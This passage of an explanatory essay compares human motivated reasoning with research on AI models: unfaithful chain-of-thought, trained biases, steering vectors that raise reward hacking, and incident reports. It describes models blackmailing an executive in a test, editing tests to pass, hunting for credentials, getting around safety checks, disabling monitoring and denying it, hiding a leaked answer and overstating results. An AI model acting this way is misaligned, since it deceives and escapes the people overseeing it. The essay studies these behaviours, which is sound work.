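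This is stronger evidence than a failure to mention the hint, because it shows how the hint produced a particular line of the argument. It also resembles Byrnes's account of someone who fixes the end of a plan in her mind and tries out beginnings. The model used the same ordinary skill, working backward from a result, to build a justification, and it took only one division to get the number it wrote down.

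Anthropic notes that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that analyzing a few dozen words can take a person several hours. The tracing also didn't explain why the model relied on the user's answer. The model may have tended to please the user, or it may have treated the answer as the best information it had about a cosine it couldn't compute.

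### Contradictory answers without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models without hints. They asked the models 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

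Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one attempt, its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked the reverse question, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its stated reason was that it makes little sense to call one place south of another when they are on different continents.

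A few inconsistent answers could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favor yes or no across that whole type of question, and its errors had to go the same way. By this standard, GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 13.49% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs). When the researchers collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the counted pairs still met the standard.

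A model may contradict itself simply because different wording leads it to recall different facts. It might recall one release date for a film when the film comes first in the question and another when it comes second, and reason honestly from each. In the typical model, about half of the contradictory pairs had inconsistent facts and the same argument, so faulty recall could explain many of them. But in 18% of the contradictory pairs, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, as Gemini did. Probes also detected part of the leaning toward yes or no before the reasoning began.

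If this is rationalization, it takes very little to trigger. A bias toward the word "no" is hardly a desire, and it doesn't protect an identity or a commission. The result fits Cushman's view that people can make up reasons for their actions without having wanted a particular conclusion.

Models with extended reasoning generally contradicted themselves less than models without it, but more reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more often when it could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) than when it could write 1,024. With the higher limit, it made up grounds for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information. Kunda suspected something similar happens when people put more effort into a question they already want to answer one way.

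Arcuschin and colleagues also found models claiming to have justified mathematical answers when they hadn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, had to find every exponent for which a certain equation has whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers with an exponent of 2, saw that they failed, claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and concluded that the only exponent that works is 1. The answer was correct, but the model hadn't proved it. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step obviously invalid. Mercier and Sperber expect this pattern in people, who are better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own.

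### Why a hint is a poor stand-in for a drive

A hint supplies a conclusion for one question, whereas the player's wish to go on lasted all evening. A model that answers B because of the professor's hint has no leaning toward B on the next question. The tendency to answer "no" is somewhat closer to a drive because it lasts across a whole class of questions, but it is a tendency to give a particular word, not to seek something the model could obtain in other ways.

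Following a hint also takes no ingenuity, because the model can always just write the hinted answer and never needs a method that training hasn't taught it. These experiments can therefore show that something other than the merits of a question changed a model's answer and shaped its argument, but they can't show whether a drive would lead a model to plan.

A researcher could add the missing obstacle by making the answer form reject B, then check whether the model edits the file that controls the form. She would have to repeat the test with answers the model had reached on its own, since a model that was sure of its answer might also try to edit the file.

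## Experiments that train a tendency or change a model's internal state

Researchers can train a model to favor one kind of outcome and then tell it to do the opposite, which approximates a drive more closely than a hint does. They can also change a model's internal activity while it works, much as psychologists compare hungry people with people who have just eaten.

### Training a tendency and then forbidding it

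In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one tendency into each of several copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. One copy learned to recommend safe options over gambles, and another learned to recommend gambles. A third learned to recommend smaller payoffs now over larger ones later, and a fourth learned the reverse. A fifth learned to comply with harmful requests that the model had refused before training, such as a request for instructions on robbing a bank.

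Howe and Carroll used 288 questions about risk, 299 about timing and 300 harmful requests, and set aside about a fifth of each for testing. The model wrote 16 responses to every training question. On the questions about risk and timing, a response scored 1 if it recommended the favored option and 0 otherwise. For the harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated compliance from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the copy was to give each one. If the copy was 70% likely to give a 9 and 30% likely to give a 6, the response scored 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1. The training then made the model more likely to write responses like the best of the 16 and less likely to write ones like the worst. Howe and Carroll repeated this for ten rounds.

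In the tests, each copy received written principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned. For example, the copy trained to recommend immediate payoffs had to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit. As training went on, all five copies followed their principles less.

Their reasoning also became more motivated. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, was given the principles, the question and the reasoning, and rated the reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). The ratings rose in all five cases. In one response, a model argued that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism. In another, a model that should have chosen the larger, later payoff wrote that it might not even need it in a year. Gemini accepted this argument and rated the reasoning 1.

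The results for risk are the most informative because Howe and Carroll gave the two copies opposite tendencies, much as the organizers of a debating competition assign sides. If only the cautious copy had made poor excuses, that might have been because small models reason badly about gambles. But both copies argued for whatever their training had favored, so the direction of the bias must have come from the training.

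To check Gemini's ratings, one of the two researchers rated 50 responses from the eighth round of one experiment, in which a copy trained to recommend immediate payoffs had to recommend later ones. The human and Gemini gave the same score in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. They disagreed completely in one case, where one gave a 1 and the other a 5. This is good agreement, but it comes from one rater and one experiment. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. They also found that motivated reasoning can mislead a small model that reviews it.

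The two raters may also have agreed without measuring motivated reasoning. Both could see the principles, and a rater who notices that an argument leads to a forbidden recommendation may call it motivated for that reason alone. Consistent with this, the share of reasoning rated fully genuine closely tracked obedience as both fell. Raters could also judge arguments from a model without the trained tendency that was told to argue for the same forbidden option. If those arguments were rated equally bad, the ratings would be weak evidence about how the trained tendency affects reasoning.

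Another concern is that, on the questions about risk and timing, the main prompt told the model to say what it thought the right answer was and then to work through the principles one by one. A model that has already given an answer is likely to spend the rest of its response defending it. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in one go and has read the principles before it gives its first answer. But it may have read them without working out what they imply.

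They therefore tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the principles. The models obeyed more on average, but in most settings their obedience still declined over training, less smoothly than before. The same pattern appeared with the prompt for harmful requests, which never asked for a first answer. So asking for an answer first probably exaggerates the effect without being its only cause.

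Howe and Carroll's training was also unrealistically one-sided, since every example rewarded the unwanted tendency. They don't know whether a model would pick up the same habit if only 5% of the examples rewarded that tendency.

Trained tendencies can override instructions in programming too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks by writing its own version of the test function that always reported success. It both gave a wrong solution and cheated this way in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating.

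### Whether the written reasoning does anything

The excuses in such experiments may not affect the model's answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a high-scoring response contained, whether or not it contributed to the score. Howe and Carroll's model may have learned to recommend the immediate payoff as soon as it reads the question, and also to write a paragraph about each principle, without the paragraphs affecting the recommendation. This is called *vestigial reasoning*. If this explanation is right, the text only looks like rationalization, because there is no actual reasoning that the trained tendency could distort.

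A preliminary study, *Do models say what they learn?*, gives some evidence on both sides. It trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, to assess loan applications. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Its instructions were to judge whether the applicant would repay the loan, but the training rewarded the model for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

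After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule. On 2,000 new applications, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only when summarizing the application.

The reasons the model did give depended on the applicant's nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When he was Canadian, the model called this a minor concern and the $5,000 loan relatively small. When he was American, it called the same loan a significant part of his income and the risk of default relatively high. Kunda describes people doing much the same, applying a sound principle only where it helps their case.

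To find out whether these reasons affected the recommendations, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning, and had the model give its recommendation again. If the reasoning had no effect, the recommendations should have changed to match the new nationality. About 85% stayed the same, so the reasoning usually determined the recommendation once it was written.

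But the model could also apply the nationality rule without written reasoning. In a later test, the trained model had to answer immediately, and it still followed the rule most of the time. "Vestigial" is too strong a word for the reasoning, because it can determine the recommendation even when the application supports a different one. The word does fit in that the training would have succeeded without any reasoning.

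The model does not mention nationality because training can only strengthen things a model already does at least occasionally, and this one probably almost never gave nationality as a reason before training. The researchers also trained models on other rules, based on traits such as age or occupation. These models came to cite the relevant trait somewhat more often if citing it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. A model can therefore omit the real reason for its decisions without any plan to hide it.

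Other studies disagree about how much models trained by reinforcement learning depend on their written reasoning:

- *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks, cutting the reasoning short left the answers essentially unchanged.
- *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that nearly all of its models became more likely to give their final answer as they saw more of their reasoning, which suggests they were using it.
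- *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 really depended on their written steps, while those of some other models were mostly decoration.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks, since a model has little use for written steps on a question it can answer immediately. Howe and Carroll think their questions were of this kind, so vestigial reasoning remains a serious possibility in their experiments. A good test would be to give their trained models someone else's reasoning, as in the loan study.

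### Pushing a decision before the reasoning starts

Researchers can also create a leaning without any training, by *steering* the model. They record its internal activity in two kinds of situation, average each kind, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, or *vector*, that represents the difference. Adding it to the model's activity while it works pushes the model toward one side, and subtracting it pushes the other way:

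steered activity = normal activity + strength × (average activity of kind A − average activity of kind B)

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, changed their models' early activity, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin only read it. They studied a different kind of decision, whether to use a software tool to answer a request, in two small models (Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B). They changed the activity using a vector built from activity recorded just before the reasoning began.

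At the highest strengths, steering changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and the steering direction. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play music when it wasn't steered, but with steering it reasoned that the user must want the volume function and set the volume to 100.

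Two larger models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the reasoning with and without steering. In one test of Qwen, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made the model use a tool it would not otherwise have used. They judged that the model had supported its decision with invented facts, default values or user wishes in 53 of these cases, and had noticed but dismissed a good reason not to use the tool in the other five.

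In the same test, steering changed 62% of Qwen's decisions when the model reasoned first and only 29% when it answered directly. Perhaps reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find a justification, as Kunda suspected it does for people. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so longer responses were also steered for longer. The continued steering also means the experiment doesn't show that the decision was fully settled before the model began to reason.

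### Desperation as a hot state

The closest parallel in a model to a hot state comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. They then recorded the model's activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. To filter out patterns unrelated to emotion, they also removed the main patterns of variation in the model's activity on neutral text.

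The resulting "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. The vectors also respond to a situation's meaning, not only its wording. In messages that differed only in how much Tylenol a user reported taking, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels.

Changing these patterns changed what the model preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points. By the usual Elo formula, the model would then pick that activity 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. The patterns resemble Loewenstein's visceral factors in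 that they change preferences. These results don't show that the model feels anything, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a more accessible account of the work, reports that the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed during a long programming session that it was running out of tokens. The vector also became active in a test where Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its activity was low at first, rose after each failure and peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that worked only on the test cases. The activity died down once the shortcut passed the tests.

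Steering confirmed that the pattern affects behavior. On a set of similar impossible tasks, adding the "desperate" pattern increased reward hacking as much as subtracting the "calm" pattern did, and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" also produced outbursts in capital letters, but when "desperate" was added, the reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical. Tone is therefore not a reliable sign of whether something like desperation is affecting a model.

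Anthropic also tested an early, unreleased version of the model as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when Anthropic pushed the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when Anthropic pushed it the other way. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

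Moderate anger increased blackmail, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. This is some evidence that a strong state can make a model plan worse, as a hot state may in people.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt the comparison with human emotion. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They argue that a model's emotion patterns only change what it writes, as any other information in the prompt would, because each step of its computation has a fixed structure. The objection about duration is a good one, since Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns mostly reflect the text the model is processing or about to write and don't persist as a lasting mood, although the model can retrieve the emotion from earlier text. The objection about attention is weaker, because even with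 a fixed structure, the parts of the text the model draws on depend on its activity. Researchers could therefore measure whether desperation narrows the range of text it uses.

An informal attempt to repeat the blackmail experiment on another model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, found much smaller effects. According to *Gemotions*, the model used blackmail 86% of the time without steering, 89% with desperation added and 82% with calm added. The changes go in the expected directions, but the model already used blackmail so often without steering that there was little room for an increase.

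### When a task goes badly

Unlike a craving, which is for something in particular, desperation can be about almost anything. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a pattern more closely tied to failing at a task. They had models write 1,774 stories in which everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or training a rescue dog, went well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and were not supposed to use emotional words. The difference between the two kinds of story gave a vector they call *task badness*.

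They then gave Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. They told the model not to modify the tests, so the right response was to report the problem. In the runs where the model eventually cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the model's activity during the ten turns before it first tampered with a test. In the other runs, task badness barely changed. By the end of the runs with cheating, task badness had fallen to 0.8%, while it stayed at 5.6% in runs where the model kept failing honestly. The pattern resembles a drive that builds up and then subsides once satisfied.

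However, in 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level at which cheating began in other runs, so reaching that level was not enough to trigger cheating.

On one task where the model almost always cheated, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted several vectors at the same strength:

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
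| The task is impossible | 80% |
| The task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Even subtracting the nostalgia vector reduced cheating somewhat, so part of the drop may come simply from disturbing the model, although a random vector had no effect. On another task, where the model cheated 41% of the time, adding the task badness vector raised the rate to 87%.

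At these strengths, the model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy. With less task badness, it kept submitting honest attempts for longer, often until it reached the limit. With more, it gave up on them and turned to cheating sooner, but the cheating was no more inventive. When it cheated at either strength, it edited the test and gave an excuse, such as that the test contained a typo.

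Subtracting twice as much task badness stopped the cheating completely, but it did so by distorting the model's beliefs about its results. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even just after receiving a message that it had failed. This distortion is much cruder than any in the experiments on people, and a developer who counted only cheating could mistake the model for an honest one.

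The results differed in other models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs with cheating, and adding more of it didn't increase cheating. Steering Gemma changed how often it cheated on the impossible programming tasks, but not on a business task where it was unclear whether the rules allowed opening a competitor's file. Even in Qwen, the steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before cheating, so task badness probably explains only part of the model's ordinary cheating.

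### The results and the five predictions

*Justifications should become more strained as the conflict grows.* Howe and Carroll's results fit this fairly well, since the models' reasoning got worse as training strengthened the tendency their instructions opposed. The loan model's reasons also varied with the application, so they weren't a stock explanation. But the ratings of the models' reasoning may partly reflect disobedience, and the prediction is about how strained the excuses are in conflicts of different severity. The questions about timing would allow a better test, because the later payoff is much larger in some than in others. A model trained to prefer immediate payoffs should give its most strained excuses when waiting would increase the payoff most.

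These experiments hardly test the prediction that better reasoners should produce better justifications, not fewer. Howe and Carroll trained only one size of model, and the three models in *Breaking Bad* differ in too many ways to compare by ability. Training several sizes of the same model toward the same tendency would be more informative.

*A strong drive should crowd out other considerations.* The evidence is mixed. The prediction is about instructions unrelated to the drive, and nobody measured those. Trained models did play down principles that stood in their way, and the programming model ignored a ban on cheating, but those principles and that ban were related to the drive. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen moderately, its performance on general tests changed little, which is slight evidence against a broad narrowing of attention. But these tests were separate tasks,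 so they didn't compete with the task that was going badly.

*Rewarding accuracy before presenting the evidence should weaken the effect.* The closest test used a stricter prompt, which instructed the models to follow the principles without first giving their own answer. The models obeyed more with this prompt, much as the order of information mattered for the financial advisers. But the prompt was an instruction, not a reward for accuracy, and most of the decline in obedience remained.

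*A drive should lead a model to use methods that training never taught it.* The evidence for this is thin. The models in Howe and Carroll's experiments only had to recommend one of two options or comply with a request. The programming model used the trick that training had rewarded, and more task badness didn't change how Qwen cheated.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an older case that comes a little closer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too heavily to write positive text. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very well, so the model learned to steer its text toward a wedding party whatever the prompt. This takes general writing skill, and a narrow tendency was directing that skill. But training had rewarded this behavior on many prompts, so it may have been a well-practiced habit.

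*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier findings that training a model on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. A trained tendency can therefore spread beyond the subject it was trained on, but a model that misbehaves in many areas isn't necessarily finding new ways to reach one goal.

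Reinforcement learning also doesn't always make models more inclined to seek power or resist control. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested OLMo-3, an open model, before, during and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They measured how often it showed behavior such as self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight. The rate rose from 25.0% before reinforcement learning to 46.1% after about 200 steps, then fell to 11.8% by the end. Testing only before and after training would have missed the peak. These behaviors could serve almost any goal, so the result is weak evidence of how a particular drive would deal with a particular obstacle.

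The blackmail experiment is the best evidence that a drive can recruit planning. Ariely and Loewenstein gave their aroused students a list of means, but the model had to notice for itself that one email gave it power over the person who wrote another. A pattern resembling desperation apparently made it much more likely to use that power. But the researchers had planted the affair for it to find, and blackmail stories are common in the text models learn from. To show that the model could find means of its own, the researchers would have to leave out the affair and see what it tried instead.

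## Reports on AI agents at work

Reports on agents in everyday use may be better evidence than the blackmail experiment of whether a drive can recruit planning, because these agents run into obstacles that nobody designed and have to find their own ways past them. The most likely drive is to finish the task, since reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks. An agent with a strong drive to finish might neglect its other instructions, which would be similar to goal shielding in people.

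Incident reports mostly describe what an agent did, and one action can have several causes. Suppose the player stayed up until two playing, but in the morning tells her partner she didn't stay up past one. She may not have looked at the clock, which is poor judgment. She may have told herself that the last hour doesn't count because she was only sorting her inventory, which is motivated reasoning. Or she may know when she stopped and be lying, which is deliberate concealment.

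### A request to end one job

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case from internal use in which a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model did this in a way that took down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

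The model may have misunderstood what its command would affect. Or it may have had some sign that other people's jobs were at risk and concluded too easily that they weren't, because checking would have delayed the task. Concealment would also require an attempt to hide the damage, and Anthropic mentions none in this case.

Anthropic calls such actions reckless, but it uses the word loosely and doesn't generally mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning or its assessment of risk. This matters because a reckless person usually knows about the risk and takes it anyway, so reading the word in its ordinary sense would rule out a misunderstanding.

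Researchers could separate the explanations by returning the model to the point just before it ran the command and asking which jobs the command would end. If the model listed only one job, it had misunderstood the command. If it listed everyone's jobs, the researchers could present the same command as a colleague's and ask whether it was safe. A model that objected to the colleague's command but ran its own would show the kind of bias that Mercier and Sperber expect in people.

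### Persistence at obstacles

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The clearest theme in employees' feedback on the final version was a milder problem. The model kept trying to complete tasks when an obstacle called for waiting for a person.

Automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. They were most common when the model lacked needed access or a bug or outage stopped its work. This fits a drive to finish, but it is weak evidence for one, since a model can only try to get around an obstacle when there is one. The attempts were never subtle and often failed. In at least a few training episodes, the model retried a failed action hundreds of times, more like James's iron filings, which stay pressed against an obstacle, than like Romeo, who finds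 a way around it.

Anthropic also tested whether models act destructively when under pressure to finish. In the test, the model is partway through a task that is hard to complete without side effects, is short of time, and can't reach a person. It fails if it does something destructive without permission or gives up before looking properly for a safe solution, so it can't do well just by avoiding risk. The final version of Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time and gave up too soon 0.5% of the time, a combined failure rate of 0.8%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the findings, puts the combined rate at 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Part of the improvement may come from giving up less often.

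In another test, Anthropic took real sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose the next action. Both acted destructively less than half the time, Mythos Preview less often than Opus 4.6. This fits a weak leaning better than a firm drive, which should have made the models repeat the original actions more reliably. A model that takes a destructive step one time in ten will do so many times over thousands of tasks, but if it returns to the same point, it will usually do something else.

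A model can cause more incidents even if its rate of destructive actions falls. If that rate halves while people give the model three times as much work, incidents rise by 50%. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model up to that time, but also probably the riskiest, and compares it to a skilled mountain guide whose clients go on more dangerous climbs.

The best example of a model pursuing a goal inventively comes from a business simulation by Andon Labs, an outside tester. Several models ran competing vending machines, with instructions to maximize profit and a warning that all but the most profitable would be shut down. An earlier version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then tried to dictate the competitor's prices by threatening to cut off those supplies. Neither of the two older Claude models in the comparison did this. The model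 was clearly planning, but for a goal the testers had assigned, so the result doesn't show that an unwanted drive could direct the same ability.

The problem continued in later models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively while pursuing a user's goals. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. In a simulated repeat of one of those tests, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at concerning rates. It doubts that the same behavior would arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack.

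### Evidence from inside the model

Anthropic examined some of the Mythos Preview incidents with two tools. One identifies *features*, patterns in the model's activity that tend to respond to a particular idea. The other, an *activation verbalizer*, translates the model's activity at one point in the text into words.

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it had no credentials for signing, and the user replied that it had done this before. The model then searched for credentials that nobody had given it. During the search, features related to security risks, persisting after failure, and words such as "jackpot" were active. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to accomplish the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

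If so, the drive overrode the model's belief without changing it, as Charlie T's craving did. But the user's reply also gave the model some reason to think it was entitled to the credentials, so it may instead have been mistaken about whether it had permission. Repeating the session with a neutral reply would help decide between these explanations.

Another session looks more like motivated reasoning. A safety check rejected part of a script, and the model acknowledged that this was appropriate. It then planned another way to get the same result. Features related to evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate, with phrases such as "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". The model had apparently found an interpretation that allowed what it had just agreed it shouldn't do. When the check rejected the new version too, the model wrote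 the script without the forbidden part.

These tools don't give a transcript of the model's thoughts. A feature's label is the researchers' interpretation, and a feature for risk can be active even if the model hasn't knowingly decided to take the risk. In the credentials case, when Anthropic's researchers weakened a feature for unsafe code, the model used ordinary means and didn't consider searching for credentials. When they strengthened it considerably, the model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. The feature seems to represent both the risky idea and something like disapproval of it, so researchers can't tell from its activity alone whether the model will take the risk or refuse.

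Many of the destructive actions seem to result from haste. Anthropic generally found that the model was less likely to act destructively if it first reasoned in writing, apparently because this drew attention to the risks. If the reasoning had mainly supplied excuses for destructive actions, it should have helped much less.

Steering experiments also supported this. Adding patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed made an earlier version of the model think less and act destructively more often, while adding patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. This is nearly the reverse of the emotion experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which desperation increased cheating and calm reduced it. But the two sets of experiments looked at different behaviors. A model that cheats on an impossible task has usually failed several times already, whereas a model that deletes the wrong files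 may just not have stopped to check. An agitated state such as desperation is therefore a poor explanation of these destructive incidents, even if it explains some cheating.

### Hiding a mistake

A few incidents did involve concealment. In one, Anthropic had told an earlier version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without disclosing that it had seen it in the search results. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

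The search was probably an accident, since no worrying features were active when the model wrote it. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then reasoned that it hadn't meant to see the answer, and features related to rationalization were active as it did so. Its reasoning was true but didn't justify using the answer. Only the last step, the wider margin, clearly required a plan to mislead someone, so an incident that ends in concealment can begin with poor judgment.

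Monitoring found clear cases of cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and none with the final version. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the later cybersecurity incidents.

Outside testers got less reassuring results when they started models partway through sabotaging AI safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, what it told others differed from its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. No model started such sabotage on its own in the testers' other scenarios, so these results are evidence of how a model might continue a deception, but they don't measure how often a model would start one.

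### OpenAI's long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. One task was to find a faster way to train a small language model, as part of a public contest. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on the website GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, then posted its results there.

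This is a good example of a model finding a new means to an end, but it isn't clear that a drive to finish caused it. The model may have sincerely misjudged which instruction took priority, or it may have favored the contest's instructions because they let it complete the submission. OpenAI could test this by swapping the instructions, so that the contest forbade public posting and the user asked for it. A model that misjudges authority would still follow the contest's instructions, while a model with a drive to submit would follow whichever instruction let it submit.

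Earlier models gave up on the submission when they met the same restrictions. OpenAI attributes this to lower persistence, but the earlier models also failed to find a way past the restrictions. A fair comparison would separate competence from willingness, as Everitt and colleagues do, by testing whether an earlier model that could get past the restrictions would try to.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. It openly explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. This is strong evidence that it wasn't hiding its actions from the user. It also makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely, since the model had identified the check as a measure to stop it.

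OpenAI paused internal access to the model after these incidents. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. Some apparent single-mindedness may therefore be ordinary forgetting, as the memory account of goal shielding suggests for people. Researchers could test this by starting an agent on a long task with several instructions, only some of which get in the way of finishing. An agent that is forgetting should fail to follow all of them about equally often, while one with a drive to finish should mostly fail to follow those that get in the way.

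In October 2026, OpenAI described two newer agents that had weakened internal safety monitoring while working on coding tasks. They had apparently taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them then denied weakening the monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI hadn't determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

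An agent that reads an instruction too broadly may just be bad at guessing what people mean. In that case, we would expect it to also misread instructions in ways that make its work harder. If it reads permissions broadly and prohibitions narrowly, its misreadings help it complete the task, which would be motivated reasoning. If it had a tendency to evade monitoring, we would expect it to weaken the monitoring even when this didn't help with the task.

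The false denial needs its own explanation. The agent may have lost track of one change among many. If so, it should be just as likely to deny a trivial change, such as renaming a file. It may instead have decided that the change didn't count, or it may have known what it had done and lied. Investigators would first check its chain of thought just before the denial, though the experiments with hints showed that a model can leave out what influenced it.

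### Overstated research results

An agent can also misreport how well its work went. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one and had overstated their results in their write-ups. Anthropic similarly found that an early version of Mythos Preview tended to misrepresent its work by making up completed steps or inputs, or by knowingly submitting incorrect proofs in difficult mathematics.

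If Anthropic is right that the model knew the proofs were wrong, the proofs were neither plain errors nor sincere motivated reasoning. An exaggerated research write-up is harder to judge. Plain errors should make results look worse about as often as better. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of write-ups, and 18 of them favor the model's method. If each error were equally likely to go either way, 18 or more would favor the method in only about one of every 5,000 such sets.

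Even a very lopsided set of errors can arise without a motive. Suppose a model tries 20 changes to a training method, none of which has any real effect, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than no change. A model that reports this result measured everything correctly but did not correct for having picked the best of 20, a mistake human researchers often make too.

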